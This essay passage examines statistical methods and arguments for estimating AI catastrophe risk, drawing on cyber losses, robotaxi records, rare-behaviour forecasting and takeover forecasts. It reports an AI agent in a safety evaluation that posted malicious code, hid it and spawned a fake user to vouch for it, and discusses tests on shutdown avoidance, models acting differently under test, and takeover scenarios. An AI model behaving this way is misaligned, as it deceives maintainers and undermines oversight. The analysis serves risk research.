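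*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyzes 1,498 incidents from this tracker. The ratings cover ten kinds of harm but only rank severity, so they show that a severe incident is worse than a minor one, but not whether it is three times or three thousand times as bad. The paper therefore measures how unevenly the ratings are spread, which can help set priorities but does not give a tail exponent.

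The entries also differ in kind. Of the 1,498 incidents, 567 involve malicious use and 314 involve failures and limitations of the AI systems themselves. Even if every entry had a dollar figure, a curve fitted to all of them would combine deepfake scams with robotaxi crashes. There is little reason to think that either grows into a disaster the way an AI system that escapes control might.

No one has soundly fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to losses from AI incidents. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about catastrophes that would hit many of an AI company's customers at once. It finds no historical losses from which to estimate how such failures cluster, and concludes that analogies with events such as cloud outages are the only option.

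*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) shows how such borrowing could work. To model a warehouse robot run by AI, an analyst starts with the losses from ordinary warehouse robots, then assigns a small probability ε that a loss comes instead from a generalized Pareto distribution, the family that Cirillo and Taleb fitted to wars. Experts choose ε and the shape parameter ξ until real data are available.

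Those choices largely determine the result. Suppose ε is 1 in 1,000. If the experts choose a ξ of 0.5, the chance of a loss more than 1,000 times the distribution's scale parameter is about 1 in 250 million. If they choose 1.5, the value for wars, the chance is about 1 in 130,000, which is almost 2,000 times as high. No data on AI support one value over the other.

### Cyber losses as a stand-in

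Losses from cyberattacks and software failures are the closest comparison with usable data. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (2008) found that large thefts of personal data follow a power law above about 70,000 victims. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent fit in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*. They wanted to know how often to expect a cyber disaster larger than any so far.

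Researchers used a language model to search cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for events that affected more than one organization. They found just over 150, linked to more than 5,000 claims. Insurance payouts do not show the full economic loss, so the researchers measured each event by the number of victims who filed a claim, adjusted for the number of claims that year. Four of the events were on an earlier list of cyber catastrophes, and all four were among the ten largest by this measure.

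Using the method that Clauset applied to wars, they got a density exponent of 1.74, or a tail exponent of 0.74, with a p-value of 0.524. The exponent is close to those for wars and means that events ten times as large are about 5.5 times as rare. A log-normal and a power law with a cutoff both fit slightly better, but not significantly. As with the 51 large wars, the data are consistent with a power law but don't show that it is the right curve.

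Henderson and colleagues then extended the curve to events larger than the 2023 breach of the file-transfer program MOVEit, the largest in their data. They repeated the fit on 10,000 resampled versions of the data and averaged the waiting times. They estimated that an event 100 times as large as MOVEit, which they equate with a loss of about $200 billion, should come once every 206 years. They find this reassuring because insurers have survived natural disasters of that size.

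The standard deviation of that waiting time is 621 years, three times the estimate. Averaging waiting times also makes a disaster look rarer than averaging its yearly chances does. If half the samples implied a wait of 20 years and half a wait of 400, the average wait would be 210 years, but the average yearly chance would be 2.6 percent, or once every 38 years. Their figure of one MOVEit-sized event every 4.2 years, combined with only the best-fitting exponent, gives a wait of about 127 years for the larger event.

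The longer history also fits the curve poorly. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, the earlier list of catastrophes contains nine events at least ten times as large in 28 years, whereas the curve predicts about one. Henderson and colleagues reply that 82 percent of the losses on that list came between 1998 and 2004, and that the number of victims is only a rough guide to cost. The first reply may be right, but it means the process changed over time. If the danger fell after 2004, it could also rise, and AI that helps attackers is an obvious reason it might.

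### When a short record is enough

A short record can still reveal a change in the rate of frequent events. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October 2026, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or at most about 105 per 16 days. The October figure is about eight times as high, a difference that chance cannot plausibly explain.

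Even a doubling of the spring rate would soon stand out. At that rate, two days bring about 13 reports on average, and the chance of 26 or more is about 0.1 percent. This assumes that reports arrive independently, which is doubtful because one attack on a shared supplier can lead to reports from many of its customers. But the increase is so large that this hardly matters. Even if every attack produced ten reports, there would have been 83 attacks in 16 days, compared with about 10 expected at the spring rate.

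The count does not show why the number rose. AI involvement in many of the breaches is only suspected, and cheaper hacking tools of other kinds, a newly discovered flaw in common software or greater willingness to report could also have contributed. The rise in ordinary breaches also does not show how much more likely a catastrophic attack has become, just as the number of small wars is an uncertain guide to the number of enormous ones.

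### Driverless cars

Incident records are more informative for driverless cars than for most AI systems because operators know how far the cars have driven. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

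Over so many miles, chance adds little uncertainty to this comparison. If comparable human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, they would have about 1,080 in 270 million miles, and an 82 percent reduction would leave about 194. Allowing for random variation in a count of that size, the true reduction would be between roughly 79 and 85 percent. Whether the human drivers are comparable matters much more, because Waymo chose the comparison and its cars drive mostly on city streets in a few places.

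Deaths are far rarer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation used the American rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million) without a death to show that its death rate was lower than that of human drivers, who would cause about three deaths over that distance. The rate in 2024 was closer to 1.2, which reduces the distance to 250 million miles.

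Every death in the record makes the required distance longer:

| Deaths in the record | Miles needed at 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed at 1.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 250 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 395 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 525 million |

The human rate includes deaths regardless of who was at fault, so the count for driverless cars must also include people who die when another driver hits a driverless car. Even a fleet with a death rate 82 percent lower than that of human drivers would have a 42 percent chance of at least one death in 275 million miles, and would then fail this test.

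Neither comparison puts an upper limit on the risk of a fault that affects the whole fleet at once. Human drivers make their mistakes mostly one at a time, but thousands of driverless cars run the same software, so a weakness in one is likely to be present in all of them. Atherton lists a Waymo car that drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept into a waterway, and several that entered closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California. Fortune reports that several more cars entered a freeway construction closure in November 2026, and that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

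If such a fault would arrive with a software update, the relevant measure of experience is the number of updates, not the number of miles. A company that had released 50 updates without a fleet-wide accident could rule out only a chance above about 6 percent per update, however many miles its cars had driven. Henderson and colleagues' data include a real example, the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which one faulty update to a security program disrupted organizations around the world.

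### Forecasting rare behavior from small tests

Developers can test how often a language model misbehaves without waiting for incidents, but a test usually contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular model answers billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics behind Cirillo and Taleb's fit, to predict behavior at that larger scale from the smaller test.

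A model's answers vary, so a query that produces a harmless answer once may produce a harmful one on another try. Jones and colleagues' main idea is to estimate the probability *p* that a given query produces the unwanted behavior, rather than record only whether it did. They estimate *p* either from the probabilities the model assigns to words or by sampling many answers. This can show how likely the behavior is even if it never occurs in the test.

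They then convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

The score rises with *p*. For each of the ten highest scores, Jones and colleagues calculate the share of test queries that score at least as high, then fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share. They use extreme value theory, in which the largest values from a wide class of distributions approach one of three shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises, and they assume that their scores belong to this group. They extend the line to a share of 1 in *n* to find the highest score to expect among *n* queries, then convert that score back into a probability.

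In an invented example, the riskiest 1 in 100 test queries have at least a 0.01 percent chance of producing the behavior, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 0.1 percent chance. A straight line through these two points means that −ln *p* shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of queries:

| Number of queries | −ln *p* | Chance for the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
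| 1,000 (from the test) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 2.91 | 5.4% |

A test of 1,000 queries, with one answer to each, would probably not reveal the behavior. But 100,000 queries should include one that produces it about once in every 50 attempts. The behavior can also become likely across many queries that each rarely produce it. If each of a million queries has a one in a million chance of producing it, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent.

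Jones and colleagues checked the method by generating far more queries than they used for each forecast. In their experiments on deliberate misuse, they used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The average error across these forecasts was still about 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, so some misses must have been very large.

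They compared this with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores and extends it. The simpler method underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for theirs. This supports fitting the tail separately from the ordinary cases, as Clauset did with large wars. Their method has the same drawback as his, because a line through only ten points depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test.

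In another experiment, the researchers gave a model many different system prompts (instructions that set up an assistant for a particular job) and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The average error rose to 14 points when no prompt in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model may also answer such questions differently from how it would act as an agent with real tools.

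This is much better evidence than any extrapolation from past wars, because the researchers could check their forecasts by running the extra queries, while nobody can run another 90 centuries of history. But they only checked forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as the test used, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

### Whether use resembles the test

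The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not study what happens when the two differ. The distributions can differ because attackers change their approach when one fails, and customers use models in ways no tester considered. The assumption would also fail if a model could recognize a test and behaved differently in it. A developer can reduce the problem by testing on a sample of recent real queries, but next year's queries may not resemble them.

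*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) shows how such a difference can mislead. Wang asked 21 openly available language models 10,000 factual questions and had other language models grade each error from 0.5, for a slight imprecision, to 4, for a confident invention. Two models could have the same error rate but very different shares of severe errors. He then used each model's errors on easy questions to predict how many severe errors it would make on hard ones, much as seismologists predict large earthquakes from small ones.

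The predictions were too low for 17 of the 21 models and within a factor of 1.5 for the other four. The relative frequency of small and large errors was about the same on easy and hard questions, so the slope of the curve did not explain the low predictions. Errors of every severity were more common on hard questions, and the size of this increase could not be estimated from the easy ones. The predictions had some value for ranking the models, although the correlation was modest.

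Wang's scale stops at 4, so his results cannot show whether the damage from AI errors has a heavy tail. They show that a small change in conditions can make a forecast wrong even when the shape of the distribution stays the same. Jones and colleagues forecast how often a model will produce a particular kind of output, so their work has a similar limit. An output that does no harm in a conversation might do great harm when it comes from an agent with access to a company's computers, and estimating that damage requires knowing what the model can access and who would stop it.

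## Arguments about AI catastrophe that appeal to the past

People who fear an AI catastrophe and people who doubt it both appeal to the past. Doubters say that no catastrophe has happened, that AI systems keep getting safer, or that there are no comparable cases from which to calculate a probability. Some who fear a catastrophe argue that heavy-tailed risks call for precaution even when nobody can estimate them. The dispute about war deaths helps test all four arguments, although AI differs from war in important ways.

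### No catastrophe so far

The simplest argument is that AI has caused no catastrophe and that earlier alarms about technology were false. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) complains that "we are being told (again) that this problem is especially urgent, now", just as AI companies prepare to sell shares to the public.

A better version of the argument compares AI with earlier inventions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet, and reject the picture of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They don't claim that AI is harmless because nothing terrible has happened yet, and they explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane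 or predictable.

The years without an AI catastrophe are very weak evidence that the risk is low. If the yearly chance of catastrophe has been constant since ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, four years without one rule out only chances above 53 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Someone who put the chance at 10 percent a year would have had a 66 percent expectation of seeing no catastrophe in four years, and someone who put it at 0.01 percent would have been almost certain of it. Those four years therefore favor the lower estimate by only about 1.5 to 1.

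The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is weak evidence against most current warnings, because they are about systems more capable than today's. Someone who thinks the risk was negligible until now but will be 10 percent next year would have expected no catastrophe yet, and so would someone who thinks AI will never be dangerous.

Rising capability also makes the early years less relevant. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take humans. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that the best models can complete has doubled every four months. If, for illustration, the danger doubled equally fast, the total danger to date would equal about half a year at the current level, and the next twelve months would bring seven times that total. The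 danger may not grow like this, especially if safeguards improve too, but a safe record from 2023 is weak evidence about 2027 unless something keeps the two years comparable.

The record of false alarms is longer, though there is no agreed list. If twenty technologies had raised fears of a global disaster and none had caused one, the 5 percent test would still allow a 14 percent chance of disaster from the next technology, and Laplace's rule would give 1 in 22. Some alarms also look false because people acted on them. Programmers repaired a great deal of software before January 1, 2000, so the lack of chaos that day is poor evidence that the millennium bug was harmless. The 81 years without a nuclear war also don't prove that fears of one were mistaken.

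The comparison with electricity is stronger as a causal argument that if AI spreads slowly, people will have time to notice smaller disasters and respond to them. Electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, explains that those who expect superintelligence soon predict it will break this pattern by transforming the world very shortly after it arrives. Counting earlier technologies cannot settle this disagreement, because none of them could take over the research that improved it.

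### Fewer ordinary failures

The second argument is that AI systems become safer every year, partly because companies need reliable products. Driverless cars are the best example. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) describes how Waymo began with safety drivers in a fenced-off part of suburban Phoenix with new roads and sunny weather. Driving there gave the company the data it needed to handle harder conditions, and its cars now have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

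But Skorburg thinks AI agents have developed in the opposite order, with capabilities far ahead of their reliability. He argues that this gap currently protects people from an AI takeover. An agent that keeps making mistakes in a long office task would presumably also make mistakes in a long plot. If he is right, making agents more reliable would reduce everyday failures but also remove an obstacle to a takeover.

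The number of extreme failures depends on how many failures begin and what share of them grow. Suppose that 1,000 failures a year exceed some minimum size, and that their sizes follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1. One in 10,000 will be at least 10,000 times the minimum, so one that large will happen once a decade on average. Now suppose developers prevent 80 percent of all failures but also give agents access to more important systems, which lowers the exponent to 0.8. About 1 in 1,600 of the remaining 200 failures will be that large, or one every eight years. Most people would notice only the 80 percent drop in failures. The change in the exponent would probably be detectable within a year or two if somebody recorded each failure's size, but public incident databases rarely do.

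Failures can also become less visible without becoming less common. Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training models on human ratings. *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) reports his warning that such training rewards a model for getting high scores, which is not the same as helping people. His example is a Claude agent that posted malicious code during a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. When a human maintainer stood in its way, the agent hid what it had done and created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code. If training mostly teaches models to avoid getting caught, recorded failures will fall while the danger remains.

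Fewer ordinary failures mean a lower risk of extreme ones if large and small failures have the same causes and each failure is no more likely to grow than before. These conditions may not hold in computer security. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got inside the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic. Keeping such people out would greatly reduce the number of break-ins, but it might not stop a government's hackers.

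Other measures limit the damage without preventing the failure. If an agent cannot reach the bank accounts or power stations it would need to cause a catastrophe, it will make most mistakes as often as before, but the largest will be much rarer. The effect resembles that of a cutoff in the tail of the distribution of war sizes. Developers judged by their number of incidents would get almost no credit for such a measure.

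### No reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that published estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are "feelings dressed up as numbers", because nobody has a sound way to calculate it. Researchers have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but they think none of these can be used to estimate whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another method is to rely on a theory. This works for asteroids, because physics and thousands of small impacts allow researchers to extrapolate to large ones, but there is no such theory of technology and government.

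The dispute about war supports much of this. Estimates for nuclear war and very large conventional wars vary widely with the choice of reference class or formula, and there is even less data on extinction from AI. However, this standard would also rule out assigning any probability to nuclear war, which governments spend a great deal to prevent.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record cannot show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same, except for giving 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower. Each answers a different set of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. With a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better.

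That number comes mostly from how they set up the comparison. The two forecasters agree on 99 percent of the questions, and the luck of which questions each one gets hides the small difference between them. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1 percent, roughly 1,500 would be enough to tell them apart. Fewer would be needed if someone gave a 1 percent chance to events that really had a one in a million chance. By the rule of three, 300 such questions without a single event would count strongly against that forecast. A harder problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor also raise, is that skill at forecasting other unlikely events may not carry over to AI.

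Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates of the risk from AI are too high, because people who believe AI is terrifyingly powerful are more likely to work on it, and many forecasters belong to communities already worried about extinction. They leave aside reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think that people who want to restrict others' freedom must justify their numbers. This is a position on the burden of proof, and as in the dispute over war deaths, it does not make lower estimates more likely to be true.

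### Acting without a number

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that probabilities for rare or unique events are useful and can inform policy. A government also probably can't avoid them, because its decisions imply a probability even if nobody writes one down.

Suppose a safety measure would cost $100 billion a year and halve the chance of a disaster that kills a billion people. If the government values each life at $1 million, the disaster would cost $1,000 trillion. The measure is worth its price if

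*p* × ½ × $1,000 trillion > $100 billion, so *p* > 0.0002

A government that rejects the measure because of its cost is therefore acting as if the yearly chance were below 1 in 5,000. It might instead doubt that the measure would work, but that is also a judgment about probabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They want governments to adopt policies that help across a range of possible risks, even if the risk turns out to be negligible. But they also say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk", meaning the risk of extinction or a similar disaster. One reader objected in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor's later description of AI as a normal technology partly answers this objection, but it relies on a prediction. Anyone who expects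 AI to develop like electricity must also think that an AI takeover is unlikely.

Their political argument is stronger. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster might be right about the risk but unable to explain why to the people whose freedom would be limited. This matters a great deal for a ban on releasing open models, which is their example, and much less for a less burdensome measure, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents.

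### Heavy tails and precaution

Taleb draws a different conclusion from the lack of reliable numbers. In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), a paper mainly about genetically modified crops, he and four co-authors argue that anyone promoting an activity that could cause ruin, meaning global and irreversible harm, must show that it is safe. They treat uncertainty about the risk as a reason for more caution. Small chances of ruin also add up when the risk is repeated. Someone who takes a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of being ruined.

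This argument does not require a tail exponent, which nobody has soundly fitted to losses from AI, but it does require a plausible way for AI to cause irreversible harm. Deciding what is plausible takes some judgment of probability. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments do not worry much about an alien invasion, although it could also be ruinous. They compare some arguments about AI to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. A precautionary rule has to treat superintelligent AI differently from aliens, and that requires better evidence for the AI threat than for the alien one.

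Another objection is that delay can have a heavy tail too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building advanced AI now carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, and that waiting ten years would reduce this to 1 percent. Suppose also that advanced AI could prevent pandemics and wars that have a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing an equally bad catastrophe. Ten years of waiting would add about 1 percentage point of risk from those pandemics and wars, making the two choices about equally dangerous. Slightly different numbers would favor one or the other, so choosing between them requires estimating both risks.

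The timing of a delay also affects whether it reduces risk or adds to it. Constantin reports that Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms now, until they can protect them from theft, which might take six to twelve months. He fears that if they slow down later, an adversary could steal the models or methods and race ahead.

Supporters of precaution can reply that a catastrophe, unlike a delay, is irreversible. This is a good reason to favor short delays with a definite purpose, but a weaker reason to favor open-ended ones, which leave the world exposed for longer to other dangers, some of which are also irreversible.

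### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 people forecast long-term dangers between June and October 2022 and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, who had proven records on shorter-term questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor report that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, with the middle half of experts ranging from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Few participants changed their minds, although the organizers paid them for persuading others. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the participants' written reasons were mostly speculation about what a powerful AI might do, with no quantitative model behind them.

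By mid-2025, the organizers could check 38 of the shorter-term forecasts, and found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters had underestimated it most. Language models scored much higher than forecasters had expected on several tests, including a mathematics test.

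These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to favor the superforecasters' estimates if any deserve weight. The superforecasters gave lower estimates of extinction and also expected slower AI progress, which is some evidence that their extinction estimates were too low. It isn't strong evidence, because AI can advance faster than expected without anyone losing control of it. The forecasts are also old, since the tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out.

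### Forecasts in late 2026

Some recent estimates are much higher. Field reports that in November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that AI could well take over by late 2029, and called the risk of this high. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he has said he speaks as a private citizen.

Benthall objects that people who warn of an AI catastrophe rarely say exactly what they mean by it, but Christiano does define his term. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him describing a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover is not the same as extinction, so his estimates are not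 directly comparable with those from the tournament.

In a podcast interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he puts the chance of a takeover within three years near 50 percent if AI companies take no proactive steps.

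Such estimates have to depend on what people do. In another comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, a reader pointed out that one can calculate the risk from asteroids as if nobody tried to deflect them. AI has no such baseline, because it would not exist without human activity, and companies work on control as part of making a useful product. An estimate is therefore hard to interpret or test without a stated assumption about what developers will do.

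According to Constantin, Christiano supports his numbers by citing hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced in about a month, along with METR's research on how much AI is speeding up work at Anthropic. He has no frequency of past takeovers to work from. The evidence he cites is good evidence of rapid progress, but a takeover would also require AI to speed up its own development dramatically, the resulting systems to have goals their makers did not intend, and people to fail to stop them. If a takeover within a year would require superintelligence, his two figures imply that these last steps together have roughly a 30 percent chance. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because the one in three chance assumes that nobody slows down. The record of AI progress provides very little evidence about that 30 percent.

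Other researchers are more doubtful about the speed. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that superintelligence will arrive within three years through a "software-only singularity". In such a singularity, AI systems keep finding better ways to use a fixed supply of computer chips, and each improvement helps them find the next. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the chance of the same feedback loop above 50 percent.

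A simple example shows why the two men can look at the same progress and disagree. If each round of improvement is 0.8 times as large as the one before, ten rounds add up to about 4.5 times the first. If each is 1.2 times as large, ten rounds add up to about 26 times the first, and each later round adds more. After three rounds the totals are only 2.4 and 3.6, a difference that noisy measurements could easily hide. The two men disagree about a cause whose effects have barely begun to show, much as different formulas for the sizes of wars give similar results until the wars become enormous.

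Analysts can also build an estimate from explicit steps. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates combines a chain of conditional probabilities and estimates the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent. He warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not below 3 percent. But for many decisions the mean is the right number to use. Someone who thinks that risks of 0.1, 1 and 10 percent are equally likely should act on their average, 3.7 percent, even though the median is 1 percent.

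| Forecast | Observations behind it | What the causal model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament of 2022 | AI progress up to 2022 | Mostly informal stories of how AI could cause extinction |
| Christiano, 2026 | Recent results in mathematics and AI research | AI improves itself quickly and people lose control |
| Erdil, 2026 | Much the same progress | The feedback loop probably fizzles out |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Much the same progress | The feedback loop probably continues |
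| Bates | None of an AI catastrophe | Each step's probability, given the steps before it |

Because these forecasts depend heavily on causal models, one should judge them mainly by whether each step is plausible. Asking for a longer record of catastrophes would not help, since the record will stay at zero until it is too late to use. But a detailed causal story deserves less confidence than a measured frequency. Before 1914 there were also good explanations of why the great powers would stay at peace, and they went to war anyway.

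### What war has and AI lacks

War researchers have about two centuries of records and a reasonable null hypothesis in Richardson's model, so critics can ask how surprising the peace since 1945 would be if nothing had changed.

AI has obviously changed a great deal. A model from 2022 and an agent from 2026 differ in what they can do, what they can access and how many people use them. Neither a constant risk nor a risk that grows in proportion to capability is therefore a natural starting point. The argument that a few quiet decades prove little about war applies to AI as well. But AI has no old rate of catastrophe, so the argument that the old rate of war probably still holds does not apply.

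The evidence about AI is also less public than the evidence about war. Historians anywhere can dispute the death toll of the Taiping Rebellion. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about the pace of research inside Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Outsiders must therefore decide how far to trust a summary. The war dispute has mostly avoided this problem, except that Cirillo and Taleb have not published their data.

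AI is easier to study than war in one respect. Developers can put a model in the same situation thousands of times and change one detail at a time, whereas nobody can rerun 1914 with different alliances. Developers can also look for the early steps of a possible catastrophe, such as deceiving a supervisor, before the later steps are possible. How much they can learn from such experiments depends on whether models behave the same way when the situation is real.

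### How quickly an AI record can date

The pace of change is perhaps the greatest difference. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzes figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, before developers train it to be useful. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

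The break deserves some of the same caution as the breaks in the record of war, especially since only a few of the 13 models came after February. In gw (2026), *gw's Shortform*, a forum user suggests the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had struggled to improve pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated progress at once. If so, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future. On METR's fitted line, that average is about 0.047 a year, or twice the old rate.

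Whether AI progress has sped up depends on the measure, just as the trend in war depends on the list of wars. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a METR note of December 5 about two broader indexes of capability that show no break in the trend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on benchmarks with figures on how AI performs in real work at OpenAI and Google. The forecast length of task that AI can reliably complete is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times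 Google's.

Some early signs of a change are worth taking seriously, however. METR suggested, from only six data points, that the length of tasks AI could complete had begun to double faster than every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reports that later models confirmed this, with a doubling time of about three and a half months. Anyone who had waited for a statistically significant result would have planned for the wrong rate in the meantime.

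Forecasts go out of date just as quickly. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano, writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. After three months of watching AI advance in mathematics and other fields where computers can check the answers, he expected it by 2030. Three more months of war data would hardly change anyone's estimate, because the record already covers two centuries.
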